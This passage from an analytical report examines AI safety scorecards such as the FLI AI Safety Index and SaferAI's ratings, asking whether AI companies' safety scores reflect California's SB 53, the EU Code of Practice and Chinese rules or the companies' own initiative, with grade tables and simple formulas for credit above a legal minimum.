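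This arrangement resembles the European one, in which a non-binding document helps companies show that they have met a binding duty. Yet the index treats the Chinese standard as part of the regulatory environment and signing the European Code as voluntary cooperation. The distinction has some basis, because the Institute thinks Chinese regulators effectively compel companies to follow the standards, whereas Meta openly declined to sign the Code. But the difference is one of degree, which the two labels don't show.

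The annex also describes anticipatory compliance as a normal part of Chinese regulation. Companies may follow draft rules early to keep regulators' goodwill. A Chinese company that adopts a safeguard from a draft has no legal duty to do so, but it would be hard to call the decision independent.

### A discount for Chinese companies only

The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". It adds that leaving everything to government guidance is "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. Both remarks appear in the Institute's recommendations, and the grading method does not deduct points for them. Readers will still take them as a reason to give the companies less credit.

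The Institute's notes support the first remark more in some domains than in others. On risk assessment, the Institute reports that no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks. It lists no binding national rules on safety frameworks, and the Shanghai and Shenzhen regulations don't apply to these companies, which are based elsewhere. On governance, it reports that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. The three companies have mostly Fs in these domains and nothing above a D-. The absence of rules may help explain the low grades, but the companies earned little credit here that could be attributed to regulation.

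The remark fits the Current Harms domain best. If we convert the domain letter grades back into numbers, Z.ai and DeepSeek each earned half of their total points in this domain, and Alibaba Cloud earned about 40%. The domain covers watermarking, privacy and how models respond to harmful requests. Chinese law regulates the labelling of AI content and the use of personal data, and it requires models to refuse certain requests. These rules plausibly raised the grades, but to show that, the Institute would need to compare the companies' practices before and after the rules, which it does not do.

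The index has no similar remark about any American or European company. The Institute observes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but in its company entries it presents the results as progress. It praises Google DeepMind for adding manipulation to its framework, though harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always consider. It also praises Meta for a more detailed framework. Mistral, like the Chinese companies, has no published framework. The Institute advises them all to publish one, but does not suggest that Mistral's rating reflects European law.

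The Institute could defend the difference by arguing that several American companies wrote frameworks before any statute required them. The Chinese companies have published no frameworks of their own, so there is less initiative to credit them for. This argument is fair for the frameworks of 2023 to 2025 but weaker for the revisions of 2026, when the American companies also had laws to satisfy.

Using an identical sentence for all three companies also hides their differences. Z.ai's chief executive signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the Institute found no signature from the corporate leadership of any of the other eight companies. Z.ai also signed the Seoul commitments, which Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, though it hasn't published the framework it promised there. None of the Chinese rules in the annex requires signing either document,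 so both signatures are evidence of a choice by Z.ai.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic is unusual in having separate documents for its voluntary policy and its legal duties. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as its "voluntary safety policy". It wrote that this policy would reflect what it considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law.

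The Future of Life Institute summarised both documents as they stood in spring 2026.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.2, April 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | The most extreme, such as threats to human existence | Large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | The same kinds of weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control |
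| Notable provisions | A named officer for the policy, a risk report every three to six months, a roughly annual outside review of procedures | Two tiers of capability for each risk, procedures for reporting incidents to the authorities |

The compliance framework closely follows the law. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion match the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, although the statute also counts serious injuries. Anthropic's December announcement didn't list harmful manipulation as a covered risk, but by March the framework included it, as the EU Code requires of signatories. The framework covers more on manipulation and cyberattacks than Anthropic's voluntary policy, which still has no threshold for either.

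Anthropic says that much of the compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and its model reports include tests of cyber capabilities. Because a compliance document can include practices that predate the law, it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic acts on these risks only because of the law.

The two documents may also differ in legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic has named one document as its compliance framework, presumably so that it can be fined only for breaking the promises in that document. This gives a company a reason to put its boldest promises in the voluntary document.

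In the December announcement, Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning safety commitments as competition grew. Two months later, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and weakened its pledge to pause development. This doesn't contradict its argument, because it made the change openly and in a voluntary document, but it does suggest that the law does little to protect promises a company makes outside its compliance framework.

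SaferAI scored only Anthropic's voluntary document, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose it because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework. That was a sensible choice for rating how well companies plan to manage risk, but it means Anthropic's 34% is a score for voluntary promises. Readers can't use it to judge how Anthropic writes documents that the law requires.

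The choice makes the comparison with other companies less even. The Institute lists no separate compliance document for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so each company's framework may have to serve as both its voluntary policy and its compliance document. SaferAI scored 2025 versions of these frameworks, written before SB 53 took effect, so the problem was small in the March 2026 ratings. It will grow as these companies revise their frameworks under the law while Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document.

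The choice may even have decided first place. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point because of its governance score, and it sets out its risk officer's duties in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A rating of the compliance framework alone would probably have been lower. Scoring each document on all 65 criteria would have been more useful for attribution, because the same company wrote both and would have had many of the same risks in mind. The difference between the scores would still need careful interpretation, since Anthropic may have put more into the compliance framework than the law requires.

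The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, put the two documents in a single column of its grading sheet, and its reviewers gave Anthropic one grade for both, a B-. The column takes its definition of large-scale harm from the compliance framework and its account of the risk officer and outside reviews from the voluntary policy, so Anthropic can earn credit for the stronger document on each point. The B- is a reasonable summary of everything Anthropic has published, but it combines voluntary and required commitments, which Anthropic has separated more clearly than any of the other companies.

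### Earlier pledges and laws in AI Lab Watch

When Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024, Hendrycks pointed out that the companies had already promised the White House to assess risks before releasing a model, and that an executive order also told them to check for these risks. He was therefore surprised that Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment. He also noted that whistleblower policies made up 30% of the internal governance score, although California, as he recalled, already had many whistleblower protections.

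Hendrycks wanted Microsoft to get more credit for risk assessment, because he inferred from its pledge that it was doing the work. But he seemed to think that the scorecard gave too many points on whistleblowing for something the law already provided. Neither remark amounts to a general rule that compulsory measures should earn less credit.

The inference from pledges is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks's distrust of voluntary commitments. In a later study, Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what they looked for, which supports his distrust more than his inference. Companies may have kept more of their promises in private, so Microsoft's 1% could still have been too low.

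The objection about whistleblowers has some merit, but a policy can add to the law by telling employees where to report and who will investigate, and by covering concerns the law leaves out. The objection no longer applies to the 2025 version, which has no governance category.

### Should a safety score depend on why a measure exists?

The makers of all three scorecards can argue that a safety score need not depend on why a measure exists. An anonymous channel for reporting dangers is equally useful to an employee whether the company set it up voluntarily or because California required it. A customer choosing between two models, or a government deciding which company to trust, mostly wants to know what safeguards are in place.

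Discounting measures that the law requires would also produce strange results. Suppose a company published a framework in 2023 and followed it without changes into 2026. The discount would lower its score on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. A rival not covered by the law could then outscore it with an identical framework. Strict regulation would make a country's companies look worse, and companies could improve their scores by moving to places with fewer rules.

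Motives help predict what a company will do where the law requires nothing. A developer that acts only under compulsion may neglect a danger that legislators didn't foresee, or drop a safeguard once the law no longer requires it. But a scorecard can measure this risk without guessing at motives, by including practices that no law requires. The Existential Safety domain comes close to this, since the Future of Life Institute notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address plans for existential risk. Anthropic's D+ and Z.ai's F in that domain are better evidence of how each company might act without a legal duty than their other grades would be if marked down for legally required measures.

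This defence works better for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch than for the index. The Institute describes its purpose as assessing "how responsibly" companies develop AI, which is partly a judgement of the companies themselves, and it cites regulation as a reason to think less of three Chinese companies. That remark doesn't belong beside their ratings unless the legal origin of a practice is relevant to a grade. If it is, the Institute should also ask how much of Anthropic's B- comes from its compliance framework, and why a signature on the EU Code counts as voluntary.

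## Can a score be split into the legal minimum and what a company added?

The most natural repair is to subtract what the law requires. For each indicator, company and date, a rater would estimate the score that bare compliance would earn and credit the company only with the excess:

*E* = max(0, *s* − *m*)

Here *s* is the company's score, *m* is the legal minimum on the same scale, and *E* is the excess. A company that scores below the minimum has added nothing to it, so its excess is zero.

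Suppose a company called Cedar publishes a framework provision that scores 50% on SaferAI's scale. No law covers the subject, so *m* is 0 and Cedar gets credit for all 50 points. A new law then makes every large developer publish some information on the subject, enough to earn 25%. Cedar's text and score stay the same, but its credit falls from 50 points to 25.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the credit is meant to measure. If it measures why Cedar adopted the provision, all 50 points should count, because the law required nothing at the time. Today's minimum is the right one for measuring why Cedar keeps the provision, because Cedar could now lawfully drop only the upper 25 points. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to say which date *m* refers to. The excess also doesn't prove that Cedar acted by its own choice, since customers, employees or a minister's request may have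 prompted the part that no law required.

The subtraction has to be done separately for each criterion. If Cedar scores 75% on one criterion and 0% on another, and *m* is 25% for both, its excesses are 50 and 0 points, which average 25. Subtracting 25 from Cedar's average score of 37.5 would leave only 12.5, because the shortfall on one criterion would cancel part of the excess on the other. SaferAI publishes a score for every criterion, so the method works with its ratings. The AI Safety Index gives only a letter grade for each domain, so nobody outside the panel can properly apply the formula to it.

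Subtraction is also unnecessary for some comparisons. If companies A and B both score above the same minimum, then

*E*(A) − *E*(B) = (*s*(A) − *m*) − (*s*(B) − *m*) = *s*(A) − *s*(B),

and the minimum cancels out. The method matters when companies are under different laws, or when one company's score is compared before and after a law.

### How high is the minimum?

California's SB 53 partly separates legal requirements from voluntary additions. According to the text in the AGORA archive, developers must publish specified information when they release a model and are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice. The minimum for safety frameworks is less clear. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments and the security of unreleased model weights. One vague paragraph on each might meet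 the requirement, and would probably score 10% or 25% on SaferAI's scale.

Small differences in wording could change this estimate a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet on safeguards uses a single passage to cover the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to that passage, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The words "in detail" are not in the California provision, so they presumably come from one of the other states' laws. SaferAI gives 75% for substantial detail, so a rater who relied on the Institute's passage could set California's minimum far too high.

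Existing frameworks offer another way to estimate *m*. A framework that complies with the law can't score below the legal minimum, so the lowest-scoring lawful framework puts a ceiling on it. SaferAI gave xAI's August 2025 framework 16%, and that document was still current in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. If SB 53 covers xAI and the framework complies, bare compliance in California earns at most 16% overall. OpenAI's framework, which was also still current, scored 33%, so at least 17 of its points would be excess. (Subtracting overall scores is safe here because, as with Cedar, it can only understate the excess.)

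This split is weakest in assuming that xAI's framework complies with SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe its internal governance and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The Institute found that xAI's framework names no oversight body and doesn't explicitly define how xAI reaches release decisions or who makes them. If a court found the framework inadequate, the legal minimum could be higher than 16% and OpenAI's excess smaller than 17 points.

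### Sorting four indicators by legal status

Readers can use the Institute's notes on relevant laws to sort indicators roughly by what the law requires. The table covers four indicators and gives the dates the legal duties began.

| Indicator | Provision | Since | Whom it binds | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | EU Code, Measure 3.2 | August 2025 | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The practice: evaluations that are at least state of the art |
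| Dangerous-capability evaluations | SB 53, section 22757.12(c) | January 2026 | Large frontier developers | A report: summaries of risk assessments with each new model |
| Published framework | SB 53, section 22757.12(a) | January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Both: write, publish and follow a framework |
| Watermarking | China's deep synthesis rules and labelling standard | 2025 for the standard | Providers of AI services in China | The practice: visible labels and identifying data in files |
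| Existential safety strategy | None that addresses it explicitly | – | – | – |

The European text is much more demanding than the Californian one on dangerous-capability evaluations. SB 53 does not name any test that developers must run, but it indirectly requires some testing because developers must implement their own frameworks, which have to cover how they assess dangerous capabilities. New York and Illinois will add similar reporting duties in January 2027.

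The legal minimum can also differ between companies on the same indicator if they released their models at different times. The Institute's evidence on xAI comes from a November 2025 document about Grok 4.1, before SB 53 applied. Its evidence on OpenAI concerns GPT-5.5, from 2026. A rater who subtracted California's minimum would therefore deduct points from OpenAI but not from xAI.

The formula gives a company that falls short of the legal minimum an excess of zero, the same as one that meets it exactly. OpenAI signed the EU Code, which covers harmful manipulation, but the Institute found no manipulation tests in the company's GPT-5.5 documentation. On public evidence, OpenAI's score for such tests is below the European minimum, yet its excess would be zero. This doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI may have sent the AI Office an assessment that the public can't see. But someone interested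 in compliance would want to see the shortfall recorded as a negative number.

The EU Code calls for more content in a safety framework than California's SB 53 does, including clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, though it doesn't require signatories to publish the full document. A signatory's minimum for the same provision can therefore be low under SB 53 and much higher under the Code. The Code also calls for an assurance role, such as a head of internal audit. Google DeepMind's published framework describes no audit function, although the company signed the Code.

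Watermarking has the opposite problem, because the Institute infers the Chinese companies' practice from the law. It marks DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud "Yes" for both text and images, and the only evidence it gives is the 2025 labelling standard and the government's efforts to enforce it. The score therefore equals the legal minimum whatever the companies do, and a company that went well beyond the standard would not score any higher.

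Google DeepMind also gets a "Yes" for both, for its SynthID system. The Institute lists no law that required SynthID, so the formula gives Google full credit. (The EU AI Act's rule on marking AI-generated content did not yet apply in June 2026.) OpenAI attaches identifying data to its images, which the Institute counts as "No watermarking". But the hidden label that the Chinese standard requires is also data attached to the file, and embedding a mark in the content itself is optional. Part of the difference in ratings between OpenAI and the Chinese companies may come from how the Institute applied its definition.

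For existential safety strategy, *m* is close to zero, because the Institute found that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address the subject. The same domain also has an indicator on monitoring models in internal use, where the law does impose requirements. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. A company can therefore comply without leaving public evidence for a scorecard to count.

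Independent review of safety evaluations may later give clearer evidence of whether the law or the company drove a practice. The Institute found no such reviews, and the Illinois audits start in January 2028. If reviews appear only then, the law will be the likely cause. However, the audit checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements for its framework, while the indicator measures whether outsiders have verified the company's tests, so a company could pass the audit and still get no credit on the indicator.

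### Do companies score better where the law says more?

The domains' letter grades allow a rougher comparison, although the formula doesn't work on them. Several subjects in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing have close counterparts in law, but few in Existential Safety do. The table converts the letters into grade points and averages the first three domains.

| Company | Three domains with closer legal counterparts | Existential Safety | Difference |
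|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Meta | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| xAI | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Z.ai | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mistral | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Every company scores higher in the areas that the law covers more fully, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which the table leaves out. This pattern would be expected if law drove safety practice, but differences in how hard the tasks are could plausibly explain it too. Companies already knew how to test models and publish documents, and legislators tend to require things that companies can do. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI system more capable than people, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan for doing so "sensible but entirely inadequate". That difficulty could explain both the low grades for such plans and the lack of laws requiring them.

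Z.ai shows the same pattern, with a difference of 0.6, although the Institute lists no binding national rules in China on frontier risk assessment or safety frameworks. The three domains also include much that the law doesn't require. Anthropic's best grade of the three is a B+ for Information Sharing, where reviewers credited it for publishing its system prompts, which SB 53 doesn't require.

Differences between companies are even harder to attribute to law. Anthropic leads xAI by 1.9 points in the three domains, which is more than any single company's scores differ between the two columns. If California's SB 53 covers both companies, as seems likely, it sets the same minimum for both, and something else must explain the gap, such as their priorities, their staff or how much they disclose.

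### Credit as a range

Given how uncertain *m* is, a rater could report a range of credit, from the excess alone to the full score. For Cedar under the new law, that would be 25 to 50 points. The width of the range is

*s* − max(0, *s* − *m*) = min(*s*, *m*),

so the range is narrow when the law asks for little and wide when it asks for a lot. The EU Code mentions bug bounties only as an example of how to monitor a released model, and SB 53 doesn't mention them. The minimum is then about zero, and a company with a good programme gets nearly full credit at both ends of the range. For the Chinese companies' watermarks, the range runs from zero to the full score and tells the reader nothing.

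How useful the range is depends on whether the right answer lies inside it. Four objections to the method test this.

### Companies that act early

The formula sets *m* to zero until the day a law applies, but companies can prepare for a law before then. The bill that became SB 53 dates from 7 January 2025. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reports, and it took effect 94 days later. A framework that a company wrote in those 94 days only to prepare for the law would earn full credit.

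xAI's framework shows how hard such cases are to judge. Published 40 days before the signing, it applies its threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage to "foreseeable and non-trivial" risks. SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks and uses the same $1 billion figure. The similarity suggests that xAI was watching the bills then before legislators, but it could also have come from language that companies and legislators already shared.

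A range can account for this objection if its lower end is based on the law that a company had reason to expect, which may be stricter than the law that passed. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A company that prepared for the earlier draft would have exceeded the final minimum, and the formula would wrongly credit the excess to the company's own initiative.

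### Laws that copy companies

If legislators turn a company's existing practice into law, the company loses credit for it under the formula, even though it adopted the practice first. SB 53 comes close to doing this with system cards, because a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card. Companies whose cards already contained that information had little to change.

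In Europe, the borrowing is harder to trace. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. They write that recent proposals, including the EU Code, build indirectly on both but often leave the relationship between the two implicit. They credit company frameworks with introducing capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation. The standards had long stressed that risk managers should have enough resources, a point most of the frameworks left unclear.

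Companies can also take ideas from regulators. The EU Code asks signatories to give the people responsible for risk "human, financial and computational resources". Meta declined to sign, but in its April 2026 framework it promises its director of alignment and risk "human, financial, and computational resources". The matching wording suggests that Meta's drafters had read the Code, though both texts could have drawn on an older standard. A rater who assumed that legislators had copied from companies wherever law and practice overlap would get this case wrong.

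The range answers the objection in most cases, because its upper end restores full credit to a company that led the way. But a company that copied the leader gets the same upper end, so the range can't be used to tell them apart. The range is also uninformative where the law refers to the best current practice, as the EU Code does for evaluations. When one company develops a better test, the legal minimum may soon rise to match it. That company's excess over the minimum then shrinks towards zero because of its own invention, and its range widens to cover everything from zero to the full score.

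### One rule applied everywhere

Companies often find it cheaper to use one procedure worldwide. If a developer runs the tests that Europe requires and uses the same model in Brazil, a rater who looked only at Brazilian law would count those tests as the company's own addition. Similarly, Anthropic's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't list as a catastrophic risk. Someone who compared the framework only with Californian law would count that part as going beyond the legal minimum and miss the influence of the EU Code.

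Laws can also spread from one legislature to another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom presented the statute as a blueprint for other states. Each new law creates its own legal duty, which doesn't happen when a company simply applies one state's rule everywhere. If other states copy California closely, the strictest legal minimum a company faces hardly changes, but it becomes less likely to disappear if one state repeals its law.

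A range handles this objection well. The lower end should use the strictest duty that binds the company anywhere:

*m* = max(*m*(California), *m*(EU), *m*(China), …)

This may give the company too little credit, since it chose not to limit the stricter procedure to one market. The upper end, which is the full score, accounts for that choice. The calculation still requires care for practices that a company can easily vary by country, such as visible labels on images.

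### When a company's own promises become binding

SB 53 poses a deeper problem for this split because it legally binds a large developer to the framework it wrote itself. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

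Suppose the law requires a provision worth 25% and Cedar writes one worth 75%. Cedar must now do what it promised, so the legal minimum for its conduct rises to 75%, and keeping the promise earns it no credit above that minimum. The same would apply to every company that keeps to its framework, and the most ambitious would lose the most credit. The minimum for the text stays at 25%, because Cedar may weaken the provision as long as it publishes and justifies the change. A rater therefore needs one minimum for what a company writes and another for what it does. SaferAI's ratings would use the minimum for text, while the Institute's Risk Assessment domain would need the minimum for conduct wherever a framework promises tests.

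A vague promise raises the second minimum, the one for conduct, much less than a precise promise does. Under xAI's framework, the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, so the Attorney General would struggle to show that a release violated the framework. Stelling and colleagues found legal uncertainty over what counts as a violation, which makes this minimum uncertain even for companies that write more precisely.

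The penalty may also discourage companies from making promises. Suppose Cedar would have written the 75% provision if there were no law, but publishes one worth 50% because its lawyers worry about the penalty. With a legal minimum of 25%, the range of credit runs from 25 to 50 points. But Cedar would have scored 75 without the law, so the law has lowered its score by 25 points. No value in the range reflects this, because the method assumes that a law can only add to what a company would have done anyway.

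The effect may be small. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, though several violations would cost more. The $10 million maximum in the earlier draft would have been 2%, which would have given companies a stronger reason to promise less. To find out whether the penalty has led companies to promise less, a rater would need drafts written before the companies knew about it, or the frameworks of similar companies that SB 53 doesn't cover.

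## Do scores move with laws or with company decisions?

Changes in scores over time might reveal causes that a single score can't. If every company bound by a law scored higher soon after it took effect, the law would be a likely cause, while a change at only one company would point to a cause within that company. The AI Safety Index has had four editions since December 2024, enough for a rough comparison. Its overall scores don't track when laws took effect. Its framework grades changed most when companies published new frameworks, but they barely reflect companies' decisions to weaken their pledges to pause development.

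### Four editions of grades

The series began with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which covers evidence up to 27 November 2024. The Institute stopped collecting evidence for the later editions on 24 June 2025, 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026. The table gives each company's overall grade and score.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
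|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
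| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The numerical scores are a better guide to change than the letter grades. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C after losing 0.03 points, which took its score below the 2.3 boundary. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute also published domain scores to two decimal places, which confirm that it rounds down when assigning letter grades. For example, Anthropic's 2.67 for Risk Assessment became a C+, although a B- starts at 2.7.

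The gaps between companies have lasted longer than any trend in the scores. Anthropic's lowest score in the series, 2.13, is well above the highest scores for Meta (1.32) and xAI (1.23). All three are American companies under much the same laws, so differences in law can't explain much of the gap. The companies' decisions probably explain some of it, but their resources and willingness to disclose may too.

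The next table shows the Safety Frameworks grades, with the version of each framework that was current when the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ (version 2.0, October 2024) | C (version 2.2, May 2025) | C+ (version 2.2) | B- (version 3, February 2026, with later updates) |
| OpenAI | D- (beta version) | C (version 2, April 2025) | C+ (version 2) | C+ (version 2) |
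| Google DeepMind | D- (first version) | D+ (version 2.0) | C+ (version 3.0) | C (version 3.1, April 2026) |
| Meta | F (none) | D+ (first version) | D+ (version 1.1, July 2025) | C- (version 2, April 2026) |
| xAI | F (none) | D+ (draft) | D+ (August 2025) | D (August 2025) |

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have never published a framework, and none of them has scored above a D- in this domain.

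Some grades changed even though the company's framework did not. OpenAI's version 2 received a C in July 2025 and a C+ in December. Anthropic's version 2.2 also rose one step between those editions, and xAI's August 2025 framework later fell from a D+ to a D. A one-step change can therefore come from the grading alone. Every change in this table between the last two editions was one step, including those at the three companies that revised their frameworks.

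Larger score changes coincide with new or revised frameworks. Meta and xAI went from an F to a D+ after publishing their first frameworks (xAI's was still a draft), OpenAI rose four steps after replacing the beta version of its framework, and Google DeepMind rose three steps with version 3.0 of its own. This is the best evidence in the series that scores follow what companies do, though it doesn't show why the companies published the frameworks.

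### The largest shared rise came before the laws

All five American companies scored higher in July 2025 than in December 2024, by 0.21 to 0.78 points and by 0.48 on average. No American statute on frontier AI took effect in that period, and the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began only in August 2025, although a rise at all five companies is roughly what one would expect from a new law that applied to them all. The Future of Life Institute wrote at the time that companies had "no common regulatory floor".

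Much of the rise probably came from a redesign of the index. The Institute cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and changed what several domains covered. The old Transparency and Communications domain covered mostly lobbying, testimony to lawmakers and leaders' public messages. Its successor, Information Sharing, gave credit for publishing system prompts and specifications of model behaviour, while lobbying moved to the governance domain.

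Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from a D+ to an A-, and OpenAI's from a D- to a B. If the Institute rounded down as before, these changes account for at least 0.34 of the 0.51 points Anthropic gained overall, and at least 0.35 of the 0.78 points OpenAI gained. OpenAI had lost one grade step in the domain for refusing to take part in the first survey, but it answered the second.

Meta and xAI did make a substantive change by publishing frameworks. Their scores in that domain rose from 0.35 to at least 1.3, which added about 0.16 to each company's overall score, a third or more of its total gain. Both had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework. Z.ai had made the same promise but published nothing, so the pledge can't fully explain why Meta and xAI published theirs.

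The EU's duties began during the next interval, from June to November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which signed the whole EU Code of Practice, gained 0.19 points on average, while Meta's and xAI's scores hardly changed. This difference is harder to attribute to the EU because two Chinese companies gained more, Z.ai by 0.50 and DeepSeek by 0.65, though neither had taken a public position on the Code.

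### The interval in which SB 53 took effect

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, between the last two editions. Meta's score rose by 0.22 points between those editions, and the scores of the other seven companies in both fell: Anthropic by 0.01, OpenAI by 0.03, Google DeepMind by 0.07, Alibaba Cloud by 0.11, Z.ai by 0.24, xAI by 0.52 and DeepSeek by 0.55.

A simple model shows what a common legal effect would have looked like. Write the change in a company's score as

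Δ*s* = *λb* + *d* + *g*

where *b* is 1 if the law binds the company and 0 if it doesn't, *λ* is the effect of the law, *d* is the effect of everything specific to the company, and *g* is the effect of changes in grading. If *λ* were large, the five American companies should have risen together, most clearly in the domains closest to SB 53, and the Chinese companies should not have.

The domain grades don't fit this pattern. In Safety Frameworks, Anthropic and Meta rose one step, Google DeepMind and xAI fell one, and OpenAI did not change. SB 53 also made large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, yet in Risk Assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from a B to a C+, xAI fell from a D to a D-, and only Meta improved.

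The American companies lost 0.08 points on average, while the three Chinese companies lost 0.30. If the graders' standards shifted equally for both groups, *g* cancels out, and whatever set the American companies apart left their average score 0.22 points higher than it would otherwise have been. SB 53 is one possible explanation, assuming it doesn't bind the Chinese companies.

But the comparison covers only eight companies. Of the 56 ways to pick three of them, six give an average loss at least as large as that of the three Chinese companies, so chance alone could produce such a result about 11% of the time.

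The graders may also have changed how they treated safety measures that Chinese law required. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers "noted and commended" these measures. In July 2026, it wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings reflected regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". Such a change could partly explain why Z.ai and DeepSeek rose sharply in the December edition and fell in the July one.

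Among the American companies, Meta's and xAI's scores changed most, and both changes have plausible explanations other than SB 53. Meta's largest gain was in Information Sharing, from a D- to a D+, in the edition where it began answering the current survey. Reviewers also noticed that its attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle. xAI stopped answering the survey, and most of its loss came from Governance and Accountability (D to F) and Information Sharing (C to D), two domains where survey answers matter.

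Anthropic's steady overall grade of C+ is also misleading because its letter grade changed in all six domains. Four rose and two fell, and the changes almost cancelled out.

### Why the missing rise is weak evidence

One might conclude that SB 53 had no effect on safety practice, but the scores don't support that either. A legal minimum lifts only the companies below it. If *m* is the grade that bare compliance would earn, the law by itself forces a rise of

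Δ*s* = max(0, *m* − *s*).

In December 2025, the five American companies had Safety Frameworks grades between D+ and C+. If a framework that barely complied with SB 53 would earn a D, the law did not force any of the five to raise its grade. The law could still have made their frameworks harder to abandon, and some companies may have made their changes before it took effect.

SB 53 may also have stopped scores from falling further. Without a statute that specifically requires it, a safety practice can become less common, as human uplift trials did. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute listed such trials at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One of Anthropic's trials used 30 participants to test how much its model helped with harmful biological questions, and Meta gave 62 volunteers a hacking challenge with and without its model. By July 2025, only Anthropic had run a biological trial with human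 participants, and the institute's two scorecards since then record none for the flagship models under review.

SB 53 requires frameworks but not uplift trials, and all five American companies kept their frameworks. This fits the idea that the law sustains the practices it requires, but companies may have other reasons to skip trials. Trials are slow and expensive, and a company that already assumes its model is dangerous and protects it accordingly may learn little from another trial.

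More capable models could also lower grades. Reviewers grade against absolute standards, and a safeguard that deserved a C for a 2024 model may deserve less for a 2026 model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. So a law could improve every company's safeguards without raising their grades.

Some illustrative numbers show how little the missing rise should change a reader's mind. Suppose there was a 95% chance of seeing no common rise if SB 53 had no effect, and a 75% chance if it did have one, for the reasons above. A reader who started at even odds would then put the probability of an effect at

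0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.95) = 44%.

### Mistral and European law

Europe has the strictest general AI law, and its duties bind Mistral, which is based there and came last, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which came first, second and third. Scores under the same law therefore range from 0.33 to 2.66. A shared duty can't explain that spread, though it could have raised every score, so Mistral's last place isn't good evidence that regulation doesn't work.

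The index also can't show whether European law changed anything at Mistral. The company first appeared in it in July 2026, eleven months after the EU AI Act's duties began to apply, so there is no earlier score to compare. Enforcement began only after the Institute had stopped collecting evidence.

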